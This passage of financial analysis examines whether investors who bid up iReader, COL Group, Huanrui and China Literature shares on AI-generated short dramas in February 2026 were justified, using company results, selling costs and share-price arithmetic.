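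Cheaper video could not do much for iReader by itself, because the cost of attracting viewers mattered far more to the company than the cost of generating clips. According to its annual summary, iReader spent 2.08 billion yuan on selling expenses in 2025, or 64% of its revenue, up from 58% the year before. Short dramas and related business supplied 57% of revenue, and iReader partly blamed the cost of expanding them for its loss. A 5% reduction in selling expenses would have saved 104 million yuan, more than the extra profit that February's buyers needed. But competition from half a million dramas was unlikely to make attracting viewers any cheaper.

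COL Group's loss roughly halved in the first quarter, according to its quarterly report, and its operations generated 55 million yuan of cash after using 63 million a year earlier. Seedance 2.0 was available for about half of that quarter, and a drama made with it would have needed time to earn anything. COL had been spending heavily on overseas short dramas, so lower spending there could also explain the improvement. COL warned in its annual report that owners of good copyrights were demanding higher prices and larger royalties each year. That fits the brokers' view that popular stories would become more valuable, but COL buys rights from authors as well as selling them, so it doesn't keep the whole increase.

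Huanrui had the worst result and gave no reason for its larger loss in its half-year summary (2026). Without one-off items, the loss was almost the same, at 142 million yuan, so they were not the cause. Operations used only 24 million yuan of cash, so most of the loss was probably money that Huanrui had spent earlier, for instance on dramas whose costs it now recorded as expenses or wrote down. That would also fit the 25% fall in total assets.

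The two large contracts in the summary are for conventional series sold to Alibaba's Youku and to iQiyi. In April, iQiyi and Huanrui cut the price of their contract from 540 million to 500 million yuan, which, after value-added tax, could explain at most about 38 million yuan of the loss. These figures give no indication that AI video had become an important source of income for Huanrui, although investors had apparently thought it might when they pushed its shares up by the daily limit on 10 February.

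### Share prices

China Literature's shares traded at HK$40.68 during the session on 13 February. In August the company was worth HK$23 billion, according to *After breaking investors' hearts for nine years post-IPO* (Cheng Shui Tong, 2026). With roughly a billion shares, that is about HK$23 each, or 43% less. The August price was almost certainly below the pre-launch price too, because otherwise the shares would have had to rise by more than three-quarters in the five sessions after the launch, and the gains reported that week were far smaller.

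The tax bill explains very little of the fall, since it came to about HK$340 million while the company's market value dropped by around HK$18 billion. The shares even rose 10% the day after the results. Cheng attributes that rise partly to how low the shares had already fallen. He blames their long decline since the 2017 listing on years of weak profits and a lack of new ideas that excited investors.

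The underlying profit did not collapse either. With the tax added back and the first-half profit doubled to give a yearly figure, investors were paying about 18 times earnings in August, compared with 32 times at the February price. They had lowered their expectations of growth or wanted a bigger discount for uncertainty, even though the company's AI dramas were doing well.

That makes it tempting to conclude that February's buyers were wrong, but a later fall does not prove it. Part of the fall may belong to the market. Shenzhen's ChiNext index, for instance, lost more than 20% in July alone. If a ChiNext share falls 30% while the index falls 20%, an investor who could have held the index instead is worse off by:

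1 − 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 12.5%

The remaining 12.5% may still have nothing to do with AI video. Companies change their spending, and large shareholders sell.

A reasonable price can also lead to a loss, because it averages the possible outcomes. iReader was worth 10.25 billion yuan before the launch and 15.01 billion after four limit-ups. Suppose investors thought there was a one-in-three chance that AI dramas would make the company worth 24.5 billion, and that otherwise it would go back to 10.25 billion. The average is 15 billion, so the price on 12 February would have been fair, even though there was a two-in-three chance that the shares would fall by almost a third.

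Given what people knew in February, an investor who gave AI dramas a one-in-three chance of more than doubling iReader's value was being very optimistic, whatever the shares did later. iReader had hardly any AI revenue at the time, and its competitors could use the same model. Investors could not know that producers would release half a million AI dramas by October, although the rapid growth in 2025 was a strong hint.

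Looking at more companies helps only a little. If six companies each had an independent one-in-three chance of success, all six would fail about 9% of the time, so six failures would be fair evidence that investors had overestimated the odds. But these companies depend on the same platforms and compete for the same viewers. A glut of dramas hurts most of them at once, so six share prices may fall largely because of the same bad luck.

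Later gains do not prove the February bet right either. COL's shares jumped 20% in a day more than once in July and August. After each jump, the bet looked much better than it had a day earlier, although COL's costs and audience had not changed overnight.
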